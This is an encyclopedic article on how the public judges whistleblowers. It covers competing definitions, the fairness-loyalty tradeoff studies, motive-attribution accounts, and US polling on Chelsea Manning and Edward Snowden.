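# Public Perceptions of Whistleblowers as Heroes or Traitors

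## What whistleblowing is and how public judgments of it are measured

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of an organization's wrongdoing or of a danger the organization creates. Whistleblowers often receive both praise and contempt for the same act. During the Iraq War, Joe Darby, a US Army reservist at Abu Ghraib prison, gave Army investigators photographs of fellow soldiers abusing prisoners. People in his home town of Cumberland, Maryland, called him a traitor, and the Army concluded that he could not safely return. Elsewhere, according to CBS News' *Exposing The Truth Of Abu Ghraib* (2006), he was a hero to people he had never met, and members of the Kennedy family gave him a "Profile in Courage" award.

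### Definitions

Hersh (2002) noted in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, a review of the field, that researchers have never settled on one definition of whistleblowing. The most common one comes from the management scholars Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). By their definition, present or former members of an organization blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act.

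Under that definition, an investigative journalist who exposes a company is not a whistleblower, because the journalist never belonged to it. Nor is an employee who complains to a spouse, because the spouse can do nothing about it. The psychologists Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) make both exclusions in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*. Near and Miceli also exclude anyone with the authority to stop the practice, and anyone who merely suggests a better way of doing something legitimate. An internal auditor whose job is to report wrongdoing does count as a whistleblower.

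Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower definition. Whistleblowing, in this view, is a public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organization and that the accuser freely chooses to make to an outside party. A complaint to the compliance office does not qualify. Jubb based the definition on a dilemma of conflicting loyalties, which someone who reports only internally may not face, or may face less sharply.

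Near and Miceli had already given two reasons for counting internal reports as whistleblowing. First, a report to anyone shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it, which may be threatening enough. Second, researchers can discover how internal and external reports differ only if they study both. The second reason seems decisive for the study of public opinion, because a definition limited to external reports rules out asking whether people judge the two differently.

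Whether Darby counts as a whistleblower can depend on where his organization ends. He went outside his unit but stayed inside the Army, and he told CBS News that he had not wanted the pictures to reach the media. He clearly fits Near and Miceli's definition, but probably not Jubb's unless "the organization" means his unit rather than the Army.

Neither definition requires a good motive. Jubb explicitly excluded motive, and Near and Miceli do not mention it. An accountant who exposes a fraud to ruin a rival is as much a whistleblower as one who wants to save pensioners' money. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in member states, requires them to have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Under its preamble, their motives should also be irrelevant to protection.

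Ordinary observers form a belief about why a whistleblower acted, called a motive attribution, which may be wrong. Some researchers also include motive in their definition of whistleblowing. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriateness of Research Design* (2014), quote a definition given to survey respondents that excludes anonymous reports and reports made for personal profit. A survey that uses this wording will undercount people who report for personal profit.

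Prospective warnings fit all these definitions less neatly. A prospective warning is a disclosure about harm that may happen rather than wrongdoing that already has. The European Union's directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur" and accepts reasonable suspicion as a basis for reporting them. But a breach must be an act that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules, so an engineer who warns that a lawful product may kill people could fall outside the directive. Near and Miceli's wording, "immoral or illegitimate", is more likely to cover that engineer.

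### Three routes

An insider can report misconduct internally (for example, to management or a compliance office), to a regulator or another public authority, or to the press, which here includes going directly to the public. An official route existed long before the modern vocabulary of whistleblowing. Bunk's *Whistleblowing: A Primer* recounts that in 1778 the Continental Congress made it the duty of everyone in the service of the United States to inform Congress "or any proper authority" of misconduct.

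The labels for these routes vary, which causes confusion. European Union law uses "external reporting" for a report to a competent authority and treats "public disclosure" separately. Fischer and Gollwitzer use "external whistleblowing" for reports to anyone outside the organization, including the media. Two studies of external whistleblowing may therefore cover different acts, such as a letter to the tax office and a television interview.

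The law does not treat the routes alike. Under the directive a person may report internally first or go straight to an authority. Member states must encourage the internal route where it can work and where the person sees no risk of retaliation, which is punishment for reporting and ranges from dismissal and demotion to ostracism by colleagues. For going public the European Union sets extra conditions, and a person must meet at least one of them:

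- An authority has already received the report, and no appropriate action followed within the time limit, normally three months.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
- The person reasonably believes that a report to the authority would risk retaliation or stand little chance of success, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

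Many whistleblowers take more than one route. Near and Miceli describe people who complain first to an ombudsman, then go public when nothing happens. According to the studies the European Union relied on, most whistleblowers report inside their organization. The public usually learns of a case only when it reaches the press, and may never hear about earlier internal memos. The route affects how people judge the whistleblower, so if a survey question leaves it out, respondents may assume one.

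### Four things that studies measure

Near and Miceli opened their paper with a disgruntled employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant. They wrote that some Americans put such a complaint down to sour grapes, some dismiss the flaws as technicalities, and others want a vigorous investigation. The first two groups are judging different things, the employee and the plant respectively.

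Studies of whistleblowing measure at least four things that are easy to confuse: judgment of the whistleblower, approval of the act, belief in the claim, and the respondent's own willingness to report. In an invented example, a meat company passes over its bookkeeper, Paul, for promotion. A month later, he tells a newspaper that the company relabels expired meat. Ruth reads the story and answers four questions on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly).

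| What the question measures | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the person | Is Paul honest and principled? | 2 |
| Approval of the act | Was it right to make this public? | 5 |
| Belief in the claim | Did the company relabel expired meat? | 6 |
| Willingness to report | Would you have done the same? | 1 |

Ruth's views are consistent. She thinks Paul acted out of spite, but she is glad to know about the meat. She has also seen the newspaper's photographs of the labels, and she has a mortgage. A pollster would count her as a critic of Paul if the only question were about his character, and as a supporter if it were about the disclosure.

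Something similar happened in Cumberland. CBS News put it to Colin Engelbach, who commanded the local veterans' post, that the abuse at Abu Ghraib was illegal. He did not dispute this, but he still called Darby a "borderline traitor."

"Hero" and "traitor" are judgments of the person, at opposite ends of a scale, and most answers fall somewhere between them. A respondent may think a whistleblower brave but reckless, or disloyal but useful, or may have no strong view. Psychologists usually ask for a moral character judgment, which is a rating of how honest, fair and principled a person is, and average the results. A middling average can mean that nearly everyone is lukewarm or that two camps of equal size hold strongly opposed views, and researchers can distinguish these cases only by looking at the spread of the answers.

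Of the four measures, willingness to report is the least reliable guide to what people do. In *To defy or not to defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo staged an unethical request in a laboratory. An experimenter told students that a pilot study on sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked them to recommend the study to fellow students as "exciting" and "incredible". They could report the experimenter to an ethics committee through a mailbox in the room. Of 149 participants, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported. The researchers also asked 138 other people to predict what they would do. Only 4 percent expected to comply, and Fischer and Gollwitzer give the share who said they would report as 64.5 percent. One experiment with students cannot establish how large this gap is for adults who could lose their careers, though risking a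 salary seems unlikely to make it smaller.

Researchers have most often studied people's willingness to report wrongdoing. The systematic review *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* drew on 217 studies of intentions to report. Bjørkelo and Bye reviewed 40 publications that had appeared since 2005 and found 15 on intended whistleblowing, 8 on actual whistleblowing and none that examined how the two relate. An earlier meta-analysis they discuss found that threats of retaliation lowered people's stated willingness to report but were unrelated to whether people actually reported.

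This work cannot settle whether the public admires whistleblowers, because people can admire what they would not dare to do. Even surveys of public attitudes blur this distinction. The World Online Whistleblowing Survey, which Bjørkelo and Bye describe as a study of public views, includes a question on whether respondents would feel "personally obliged" to report wrongdoing in their own organization. A high score on that question shows something about respondents' sense of duty but very little about their opinion of people who have reported wrongdoing.

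### What each kind of evidence can show

Unlike the other methods, an opinion poll of a representative sample can show how many people in a country hold a view at a given time. Its results depend on the answers it offers. A forced-choice question, such as one that offers only "whistle-blower" or "traitor", has no middle option, so the percentages can suggest a country split into two camps when many respondents may have leaned only slightly to one side. Polls also tend to ask about famous people, and some respondents know a great deal about them while others know only their names. Nor can a poll easily show why people answered as they did. A low opinion of a leaker could be due to the leak, the leaker's politics or the newspaper that published the leak.

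Vignette experiments are much better at identifying causes. People read randomly assigned versions of a short story and then judge the person in it. Half of them might read that Paul went to a food inspector and half that he went to a newspaper, with every other word the same. Because the assignment is random, a difference in ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the one detail that changed.

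The weakness of these studies is that readers have little to go on. They know only a few sentences about Paul and have no friends at his company, and they are often volunteers who do not represent any country. Such a study can establish that a detail matters, but not what share of the public would call Paul a traitor. Fischer and Gollwitzer add that participants can easily see what the researcher is after and can give a flattering answer at no risk to themselves. This is a bigger problem for studies of willingness, because a promise to act as Paul did may be no guide to what a participant would do, while a rating of his character is at least a real judgment, even if he is imaginary.

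Workplace surveys cover real events, and the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, has run large ones since the 1980s. As Bjørkelo and Bye describe the method, employees say whether they personally saw any of 18 kinds of wrongdoing in the past twelve months, which was the most serious, and whether they reported it. The answers distinguish people who saw nothing, people who saw something and kept quiet, and people who reported it. Researchers have used similar questions elsewhere. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) describes a survey of a military base that collected 3,288 questionnaires from soldiers and civilian staff. Unlike invented stories, such surveys can show how often people report wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards.

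Workplace surveys rely on memory and candor, and they are unlikely to reach anyone the employer has already driven out. They can also leave cause and effect unclear. In a 1984 study by Miceli and Near, employees who had reported outside their organization perceived the highest risk of retaliation, higher than those who had kept silent. The researchers measured this perception after the reporting, so bad experiences may well have produced it, which is more plausible than fear driving people to outsiders. But a single survey cannot establish which came first. Workplace surveys are also weak evidence of what the general public thinks, because the respondents are colleagues and managers with something at stake.

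Case studies are the oldest kind of evidence, because the first researchers in the field, in the 1970s, mostly collected whistleblowers' stories. Near and Miceli observed that most case studies concerned people who had reported outside their organization. If most whistleblowers only report internally, the well-known cases are unrepresentative and probably involve more long conflicts and harsh retaliation than usual.

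A case can show the order of events. Darby's name stayed secret for months. *The New Yorker* then published it, but nobody around him in Iraq seemed to notice. Soon afterwards Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, praised him by name at a televised hearing, and by Darby's account the whole unit knew within four hours. He told CBS News that his unit supported him, while people at home who had known him since birth turned against him. A questionnaire would probably not have recorded that sequence, or the surprising fact that his unit was kinder than his neighbors. It is harder to say why this happened, because the war, the town's military ties and the public naming all coincided. The evidence about the town is also thin, consisting of the Darbys' own account, an Army security assessment and the word of Engelbach, who was speaking only for himself.

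## Loyalty against fairness: the main psychological theory and its tests

Colin Engelbach did not dispute that the abuse at Abu Ghraib was illegal, yet he thought Darby was close to a traitor for reporting it. The best-known psychological explanation for such a reaction is that reporting one's own side upholds fairness but violates loyalty. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed this to explain how people decide whether to report. Other researchers have since applied it to how people judge someone else's decision to report.

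### How the theory works

The theory builds on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by several basic values: avoiding harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. A person can usually be both fair and loyal. The fairness-loyalty tradeoff arises when a member of one's own group does something wrong, because fairness requires treating everyone the same, while loyalty requires favoring the group.

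Reporting a colleague serves fairness, because it holds a friend to the same rules as a stranger, but it goes against loyalty, because it exposes one of the group to punishment. On this theory, people report when they care more about fairness than loyalty. Strengthening their concern for fairness should therefore make reporting more likely, and strengthening their loyalty should make it less likely. Because only the relative strength of the two matters, a bookkeeper who cares a great deal about both may keep quiet about relabeled meat, while one who cares moderately about fairness and hardly at all about the company speaks up.

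Waytz and colleagues define whistleblowing as reporting another person's unethical behavior to a third party. This definition is much broader than Near and Miceli's. It includes children's tattling and calls to the police about strangers, and many of the cases they used to test the theory involve no organization.

### The five original studies

Waytz and colleagues recruited all their participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In Study 1, 83 people answered questions about fairness and loyalty, such as whether a fair and just person is morally better than a loyal and faithful one. They then imagined witnessing seven offenses, ranging from the theft of $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. For each offense, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close relative.

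People who favored fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was .28, so the balance between the two values accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in willingness. Separate questionnaire scores for fairness and loyalty did not predict willingness. This fits the idea that only the balance matters, but in a sample of 83 it could also mean that the three questions about each value measured it poorly.

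Study 2a tested cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, and then gave them the same seven offenses. Average willingness was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average.) The effect depended heavily on who the offender was:

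| Offender | After fairness essays | After loyalty essays |
|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 4.44 | 3.56 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 |

The essays changed people's willingness to report a relative by almost a point but barely changed their willingness to report a stranger. Waytz and colleagues had not predicted this difference, but it makes sense because people owe strangers little loyalty.

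Participants could have guessed what the researchers wanted, so Study 2b presented the essays and the ratings to 151 people as two separate studies. The difference shrank to 0.36 standard deviations but remained, and only three participants voiced any suspicion. Neither version had a control group that wrote a neutral essay or none at all, so the results cannot show whether the fairness essays raised willingness or the loyalty essays lowered it.

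In Study 3, 135 people recalled a real occasion when someone they knew had done wrong. The researchers randomly assigned some to recall a time they had reported the person and others a time they had not. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had reported rated fairness (7.98) as a stronger motive than loyalty (4.72). Those who had kept quiet showed the reverse, rating loyalty 7.55 and fairness 4.51. The effect was very large (a partial eta squared of .46), but it is weak evidence of people's actual motives, because someone who kept quiet out of fear or indifference may prefer to remember it as loyalty.

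Study 4 came closest to a real report. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then did a dull task, spelling out the numbers from 1 to 30. They were then shown low-effort work supposedly done by a previous participant, whom the researchers had invented. The researchers measured whistleblowing by asking whether they should block this worker from future studies and whether the worker had broken any rules. The fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 and the loyalty group 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Participants thought they were affecting a real person's income, which makes this a better test than asking about hypothetical crimes such as stabbings. But they risked nothing themselves, and the score mixes reporting with belief, because the question about rules measures what they believed about the work.

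### Employees, children and politicians

According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analyzed answers from more than 42,000 US federal employees. Moral concern, meaning concern for the well-being of others, was the strongest predictor of whether employees had reported wrongdoing or expected to. Employees who cared more about loyalty to their immediate group were less likely to report. Employees' opinions of their employer and worries about their jobs made little difference.

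A second survey of 150 workers from many professions, who knew only that it concerned the workplace, gave similar results. When asked what drives people to report, the workers overrated organizational factors and underrated concern for others and loyalty.

These surveys support the loyalty half of the theory better than the fairness half. Concern for others sounds much more like avoiding harm, which moral foundations theory treats as a separate value from fairness. An employee who reports a dangerous drug may be thinking of the patients rather than of fairness. The surveys also cannot establish whether the concern came before the reporting, because people may describe themselves as more caring after they have reported wrongdoing.

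Loyalty begins to restrain people early in life. Misch, Over and Carpenter (2018), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, tested 96 five-year-olds in German daycare centers. An experimenter sorted each child and four hand puppets into two groups by drawing green and yellow scarves from a box. While the experimenter was out of the room, two puppets from either the child's own group or the other group stole one or nine of the ten toy gemstones in a purse. The experimenter then returned and gave the child several chances to report the theft, beginning with vague remarks and ending by directly voicing suspicion of the two puppets.

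Overall, 82 percent of the children told. After the small theft, they told on both groups about equally often. After the large theft, they were significantly less likely to tell on their own group than on the other, although their only bond with it was a scarf they had worn for a few minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, in which a worse offense adds weight to fairness. Misch and colleagues suggest that a group needs loyalty most when its members face serious punishment, so a worse offense may add weight to loyalty too. Each condition had only 24 children, and shame or fear could also explain the result, so the finding needs repeating before anyone applies it to adults.

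Politicians are a harder test, because they depend on their party for their careers and usually share its beliefs. Dawson (2025), in *Whistleblowing in Political Parties*, surveyed 1,053 Swedish politicians. One group read a short text about how much voters value fairness in politicians, another read a matching text about loyalty, and a third read neither. All then said how likely they would be to report four invented cases of misconduct in their party. The fairness text raised willingness to report by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, or 23 percent of a standard deviation, while the loyalty text had no effect.

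Dawson concludes that politicians already start from loyalty, so reminding them of it adds nothing. This is plausible, but the loyalty text may instead have been too weak to influence anyone. That would also explain why politicians who read it rated loyalty as hardly more important than the other politicians did. Dawson thinks a weak text is unlikely, because the almost identical fairness text did work.

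Dawson also asked the politicians to imagine that they had reported the misconduct inside the party and received no response for several weeks. They became considerably more willing to report it outside the party, by about the same amount in all three groups. The party's failure to act seems to have mattered more here than a reminder of values.

### Narrow and wide loyalties

Waytz and colleagues recognized that a whistleblower may act out of loyalty, which complicates their theory. An accountant who exposes a fraud may believe that the company will be better off for it, or may feel loyal to customers or to the country. Waytz and colleagues suggested that people might think better of whistleblowing if they saw it as loyalty to society as a whole, a "larger loyalty" in the philosopher Richard Rorty's phrase. In a later review, *The psychology of whistleblowing* (2015), Dungan, Waytz and Young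 advised organizations to treat constructive criticism as part of being a loyal member. They argued that appeals to justice alone may persuade only the employees who felt little loyalty to begin with.

van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, made this the center of their account. They quote Sophie Zhang, a fired Facebook employee who leaked a memo about politicians' misuse of the platform. Zhang described being torn between loyalty to the company and loyalty to "the world as a whole". In their view, whistleblowers often face a conflict between a narrow loyalty, such as to colleagues, and a wide one, such as to humanity. Which loyalty wins depends partly on how people think about the situation. Concrete thinking brings to mind the colleague who will suffer, while abstract thinking brings to mind the larger group that will benefit. So abstract thinking should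 make people report more, but mainly when loyalty is on their minds.

Their first two experiments used writing tasks modeled on those of 2013. In the first, 393 Mechanical Turk workers rated a fellow worker's clearly dishonest survey answers. Among those who had written about loyalty, people who thought more abstractly were more willing to mark the answers as untrustworthy. In the second, 192 workers judged a worker who had skimped on the number-spelling task. They were told this had happened either 24 hours or 12 months earlier, because the researchers assumed that distant events prompt abstract thought. In the loyalty group, the average rating of how far the worker had broken the rules was 4.44 for the recent offense and 5.09 for the old one. In the fairness group, the average was unexpectedly lower for the old offense (4.76) than for the recent one (5.41).

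The original effect was also weaker in these experiments. People who wrote about fairness and people who wrote about loyalty did not differ significantly overall in either one. The difference was in the expected direction both times, but it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, about half what Waytz and colleagues found in Study 4. Loyalty reduced reporting mainly among concrete thinkers and for recent offenses. The original effect is probably real, but smaller and more dependent on circumstances than the 2013 results suggested. The evidence for abstract thinking is not strong either, because the effect of distance in the loyalty group is significant only by a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test.

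### Judging someone else's report

Almost all of this evidence concerns people deciding whether to report, recalling when they reported, or reporting in a laboratory or online. Two studies come closer to measuring what onlookers think of a whistleblower.

The more direct test is *Relationships between moral evaluations of whistle-blowing and fairness-loyalty tradeoff in emerging adulthood* (Choung and Jin, 2023). The researchers adapted the offenses from the 2013 paper and asked 184 South Koreans aged 19 to 24 to rate, from 1 to 10, how desirable it was for a character to report someone else. The average rating was 6.96. Those who valued fairness over loyalty approved more, with a correlation of .21. Once the researchers allowed for gender, the balance of values explained only about 2 percent of the differences in approval. Gender was a better predictor, with women giving an average rating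 of 7.75 and men 6.10.

Ratings fell as the offender got closer to the character. Participants approved most of reporting a stranger, followed by an acquaintance, a friend, and then a close relative. Even with no stake in the matter, they apparently thought the character owed something to friends and family. But each participant rated every version, which made the comparison hard to miss and may have exaggerated the differences.

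The third study by van Houwelingen and colleagues used cases closer to ordinary whistleblowing. One involved a political aide with damaging information about a politician, and the other a researcher who knew of questionable practices in the lab. The 355 participants rated how acceptable it would be to report and to stay silent. People who valued loyalty more found reporting, if anything, slightly more acceptable, which does not fit the idea that loyalty makes people disapprove of whistleblowers. Among those who valued loyalty highly, people who identified more with all of humanity found reporting more acceptable. The whole model explained only 2 percent of the differences in ratings, so this is weak evidence. But it suggests that Darby's admirers and critics could have valued loyalty equally and disagreed about whom he owed it to.

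Both studies measured approval of the act, but not whether participants thought the whistleblower was honest or principled. They also did not measure belief in the accusation, because the stories presented the wrongdoing as fact. In real disputes, people often disagree about whether anything wrong happened.

### A rival account

Atkinson, Wesselmann and Lannin (2022) focus on that disagreement in *Understanding Why Some Whistleblowers are Venerated and Others Vilified*, published in the journal *Heroism Science*. They accept the fairness-loyalty tradeoff as an explanation of why people decide to report, but they attribute the public's reaction to what observers think the whistleblower intended and what they expect the disclosure to lead to. In *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters*, Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that people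 see whistleblowers as heroes or traitors based on the motives they attribute to them.

In this account, how observers see a whistleblower also depends heavily on what they already think of the organization. They will tend to see a reformer if they believe the organization fails to live up to its stated values, and a harmful dissident if they believe it does live up to them. Atkinson and colleagues expect cognitive dissonance to interfere with how members judge the whistleblower's evidence, which ought to settle the question. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a good person" and "I belong to a corrupt organization". Members can relieve it by changing their own conduct, perhaps even by becoming whistleblowers themselves, but it is much easier to decide that the whistleblower is a liar or has a grudge.

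Their main example is Alexander Vindman, an Army officer on the National Security Council. In 2019 he testified that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Some people saw Vindman as a hero, while some politicians and right-wing media outlets treated him as a villain. Loyalty to the country does not easily explain the split, since both sides could claim it. People who thought Trump had done nothing improper had no reason to think Vindman had exposed any wrongdoing.

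Both accounts predict hostility from colleagues, but the dissonance account also predicts that hostile colleagues will doubt the accusation. Under the loyalty account, they can believe it fully and still resent the whistleblower. Engelbach's view of Darby fits the loyalty account better, though it is only one person's view. Observers with no tie to the organization have little loyalty to defend and no dissonance to relieve, so when they dislike a whistleblower, the likelier reasons are the suspected motive and the feared consequences. Atkinson and colleagues offer a theory but no new data, so it cannot yet replace the tradeoff between loyalty and fairness, whose effects have been measured, though they are modest.

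### The trouble with heroes

If people judge whistleblowers by their motives, calling them heroes may set a standard that few can meet. Drawing on earlier research and interviews with 32 whistleblowers, Richardson and McGlynn (2021) argue in *Constructing the Heroic Whistleblower* that heroic whistleblowers act for unselfish reasons, took no part in the wrongdoing, run a high risk, bring about constructive change and would do it again. They did not ask the public whether it agrees. By their criteria, Paul, the bookkeeper who went to a newspaper after losing a promotion, would fail on motive, however serious the problem with the meat was.

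A. J. Brown, a scholar of whistleblowing, thinks the hero stereotype can do harm. Atkinson and colleagues summarize Brown's argument that much whistleblowing is unexceptional and its motives are complex, so the heroic story from films and the news fits many cases badly and hinders the good whistleblowing can do. Richardson and McGlynn quote Brown's more specific warning that treating all whistleblowers as heroes makes it easier to discredit them. An employer that cannot refute the evidence can instead point to a bonus, a grudge or a pending lawsuit. An audience that expected a hero may then stop listening, even though none of these makes the accusation less true.

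The hero label also has advantages. Richardson and McGlynn expect heroic whistleblowers to get better press coverage, and they cite Brown to suggest that the label may reduce direct retaliation over time. They measured neither the protection nor the harm. Both could be real, because the label may protect people while their reputation is good and expose them to harm once it is damaged. The label is probably riskiest for whistleblowers who have a personal grievance as well as good evidence.

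## Polls on Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, and the effect of the words used

Richardson and McGlynn described the heroic whistleblower but did not ask the public whom it admires. Pollsters came closer to asking this after two very large leaks of US government secrets, by Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013. They asked national samples whether each leak had done good or harm, and in Snowden's case they also offered words such as "traitor", "patriot" and "hero". The results depend so much on the question that no single percentage reliably shows what Americans thought of either person.

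Manning, a US Army private, gave classified documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. The documents covered the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, American diplomacy and, according to JURIST's *Obama commutes Chelsea Manning's sentence* (2017), detainees and civilian deaths. In 2013 a court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, which the Benton Institute's *President Obama Commutes Bulk of Chelsea Manning's Sentence* calls by far the longest punishment for a leak in US history. President Obama shortened the sentence in January 2017 so that she could leave prison that May.

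Snowden worked for a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. He gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records and monitoring internet use. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published the first stories in June 2013. That month, the US government charged him with crimes, and Russia later gave him asylum.

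### Manning and WikiLeaks

The 2010 polls asked about WikiLeaks and did not name Manning, so they measure approval of the release rather than opinion of Manning. In December 2010 the Pew Research Center asked 1,003 adults whether the release of diplomatic documents "by WikiLeaks" served or harmed the public interest. Pew's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) reports that 29 percent said the release served the public interest and 53 percent said it harmed it.

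Pew Research Center's *Most Say WikiLeaks Release Harms Public Interest* (2010) gives the results by party for people who had followed the news. Among Republicans, 75 percent said the release harmed the public interest and 19 percent said it benefited the public. The split was 53 to 36 percent among Democrats and 57 to 36 percent among independents.

Four months earlier, Pew had asked about WikiLeaks' release of documents on the war in Afghanistan. Opinion was much more evenly divided then. Of those who had heard of the release, 47 percent said it harmed the public interest and 42 percent said it served the public interest. Manning was the source and WikiLeaks the publisher both times, so a fixed opinion of either cannot explain the change. People may have seen less value in diplomatic cables than in reports from a war, or a second large leak may have made them less tolerant. Republicans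 changed most, with the share who saw harm rising from 52 to 75 percent.

Pollsters asked about Manning by name when Obama shortened her sentence. In a YouGov and Huffington Post poll, 33 percent of Americans supported the decision and 47 percent opposed it, according to YouGov's *Only Democrats tend to support Obama's decision*. Nearly half of Democrats supported it and 28 percent opposed it, while 78 percent of Republicans opposed it. Some of the gap between the parties probably reflects opinions of Obama, because the question was about his decision. A respondent could also approve of the leak but oppose clemency, or disapprove of the leak but support clemency.

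Opposition was far stronger among readers of *Military Times*, a news outlet for members of the armed forces. Military Times (2017) reported that nearly 90 percent of respondents to its online survey thought Obama was wrong, and 7 percent supported him. Readers chose whether to take part, so the figure does not represent the military, but it fits the theory that a leak most offends people who feel loyal to the group it exposed.

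By then, 37 percent of Republicans viewed WikiLeaks favorably in the same YouGov poll, compared with 19 percent of Democrats. During the 2016 election, WikiLeaks had published emails from associates of Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate. Republicans' new regard for WikiLeaks did not extend to Manning, its best-known source. By April 2019, Republican opinion of WikiLeaks and its founder, Assange, was clearly negative again, according to YouGov's *A plurality (36%) of Americans support the prosecution of Julian Assange* (2019).

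### Snowden from 2013 to 2022

TIME's *Support for Snowden—and His Prosecution* (2013) reports on a poll of 805 Americans taken in the first days after Snowden's leak. In the poll, 54 percent said he had done a "good thing" and 30 percent disagreed, while 53 percent said he should face prosecution and 28 percent said he should not.

Pew and *USA Today* polled 1,512 adults a few days later. They told respondents that news organizations had found out about the surveillance "through the leak of classified information", then asked whether the release served or harmed the public interest. Forty-nine percent said it served the public interest, and 44 percent said it harmed it. When asked whether the government should prosecute "the person responsible" for the leak, 54 percent said yes and 38 percent said no.

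In a national poll, Quinnipiac University's interviewers described Snowden as a national security consultant who had "released information to the media" and asked whether he was "more of a traitor, or more of a whistle-blower". *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (Quinnipiac University, 2013) reports that 55 percent of registered voters chose "whistle-blower" and 34 percent chose "traitor". When Quinnipiac University (2013) repeated the question at the end of July, the percentages were the same. The second poll ended just before Snowden accepted asylum in Russia, which might have changed some minds.

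Two polls from the same week in January 2014 were less favorable to Snowden. Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) reports that respondents were almost evenly split on whether his leaks served the public interest, and that a clear majority wanted him prosecuted. In a CBS News poll, only 31 percent approved of his actions, as Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues reported in *Most think Edward Snowden should stand trial in U.S*. The CBS News poll also asked people to choose between a trial in the United States and amnesty, which is close to a pardon, and 23 percent chose amnesty.

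YouGov later asked whether the leak was "the right thing to do or the wrong thing to do". The published figures are unlabeled, but they appear to be in the order right, wrong, don't know. If so, 37 percent of adults in YouGov (2016) thought the leak was right and 32 percent thought it was wrong. In the same order, the figures in YouGov (2022) were 39 and 25 percent.

| Dates | Poll and sample | Favorable / unfavorable (%) | For / against prosecution (%) |
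|---|---|---|---|
| June 10–11, 2013 | TIME, 805 people | Good thing 54 / disagreed 30 | 53 / 28 |
| June 12–16, 2013 | Pew Research Center, 1,512 adults | Served public interest 49 / harmed 44 | 54 / 38 |
| June 28–July 8, 2013 | Quinnipiac University, 2,014 registered voters | "Whistle-blower" 55 / "traitor" 34 | – |
| July 28–31, 2013 | Quinnipiac University, 1,468 registered voters | "Whistle-blower" 55 / "traitor" 34 | – |
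| January 15–19, 2014 | Pew Research Center, 765 adults on the leak and 739 on prosecution | Served public interest 45 / harmed 43 | 56 / 32 |
| January 17–21, 2014 | Dutton and colleagues, 1,018 adults | Approved 31 / disapproved 54 | Trial 61 / amnesty 23 |
| September 14, 2016 | YouGov, 2,937 adults | Right 37 / wrong 32 | – |
| September 28, 2022 | YouGov, 9,401 adults | Right 39 / wrong 25 | – |

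YouGov had asked much the same question for the Huffington Post in June 2013, when 38 percent said the leak was right and 35 percent said it was wrong, according to figures quoted in Daily Kos' *Glenn Greenwald highlights Pew poll findings on Democrats*. The share who thought Snowden had done right hardly changed over nine years. The later fall in criticism mostly came with a rise in the share with no opinion, so people seem to have forgotten the case rather than come to admire him.

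### Age

Younger people consistently viewed Snowden more favorably than older people did. In June 2013, 60 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that the leak served the public interest, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. In Quinnipiac's first poll, 68 percent of voters under 30 chose "whistle-blower," compared with 48 percent of the oldest group. People under 30 were also the only age group without a majority in favor of prosecuting him. They opposed prosecution by 50 to 44 percent in June 2013 and were evenly split, at 42 percent each, the following January.

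Dislike of the surveillance explains only part of the age gap over Snowden. Pew Research Center's *Most young Americans say Snowden has served the public interest* (2014) reports that age groups differed much less over the NSA programs than over Snowden. Of adults under 30, 59 percent disapproved of the programs, compared with about half of those aged 50 and over. The same groups differed by 20 points on whether the leak served the public interest. Young adults had also been more favorable to WikiLeaks in 2010, dividing almost evenly on whether it did harm, while people aged 65 and over said it did by 65 to 24 percent.

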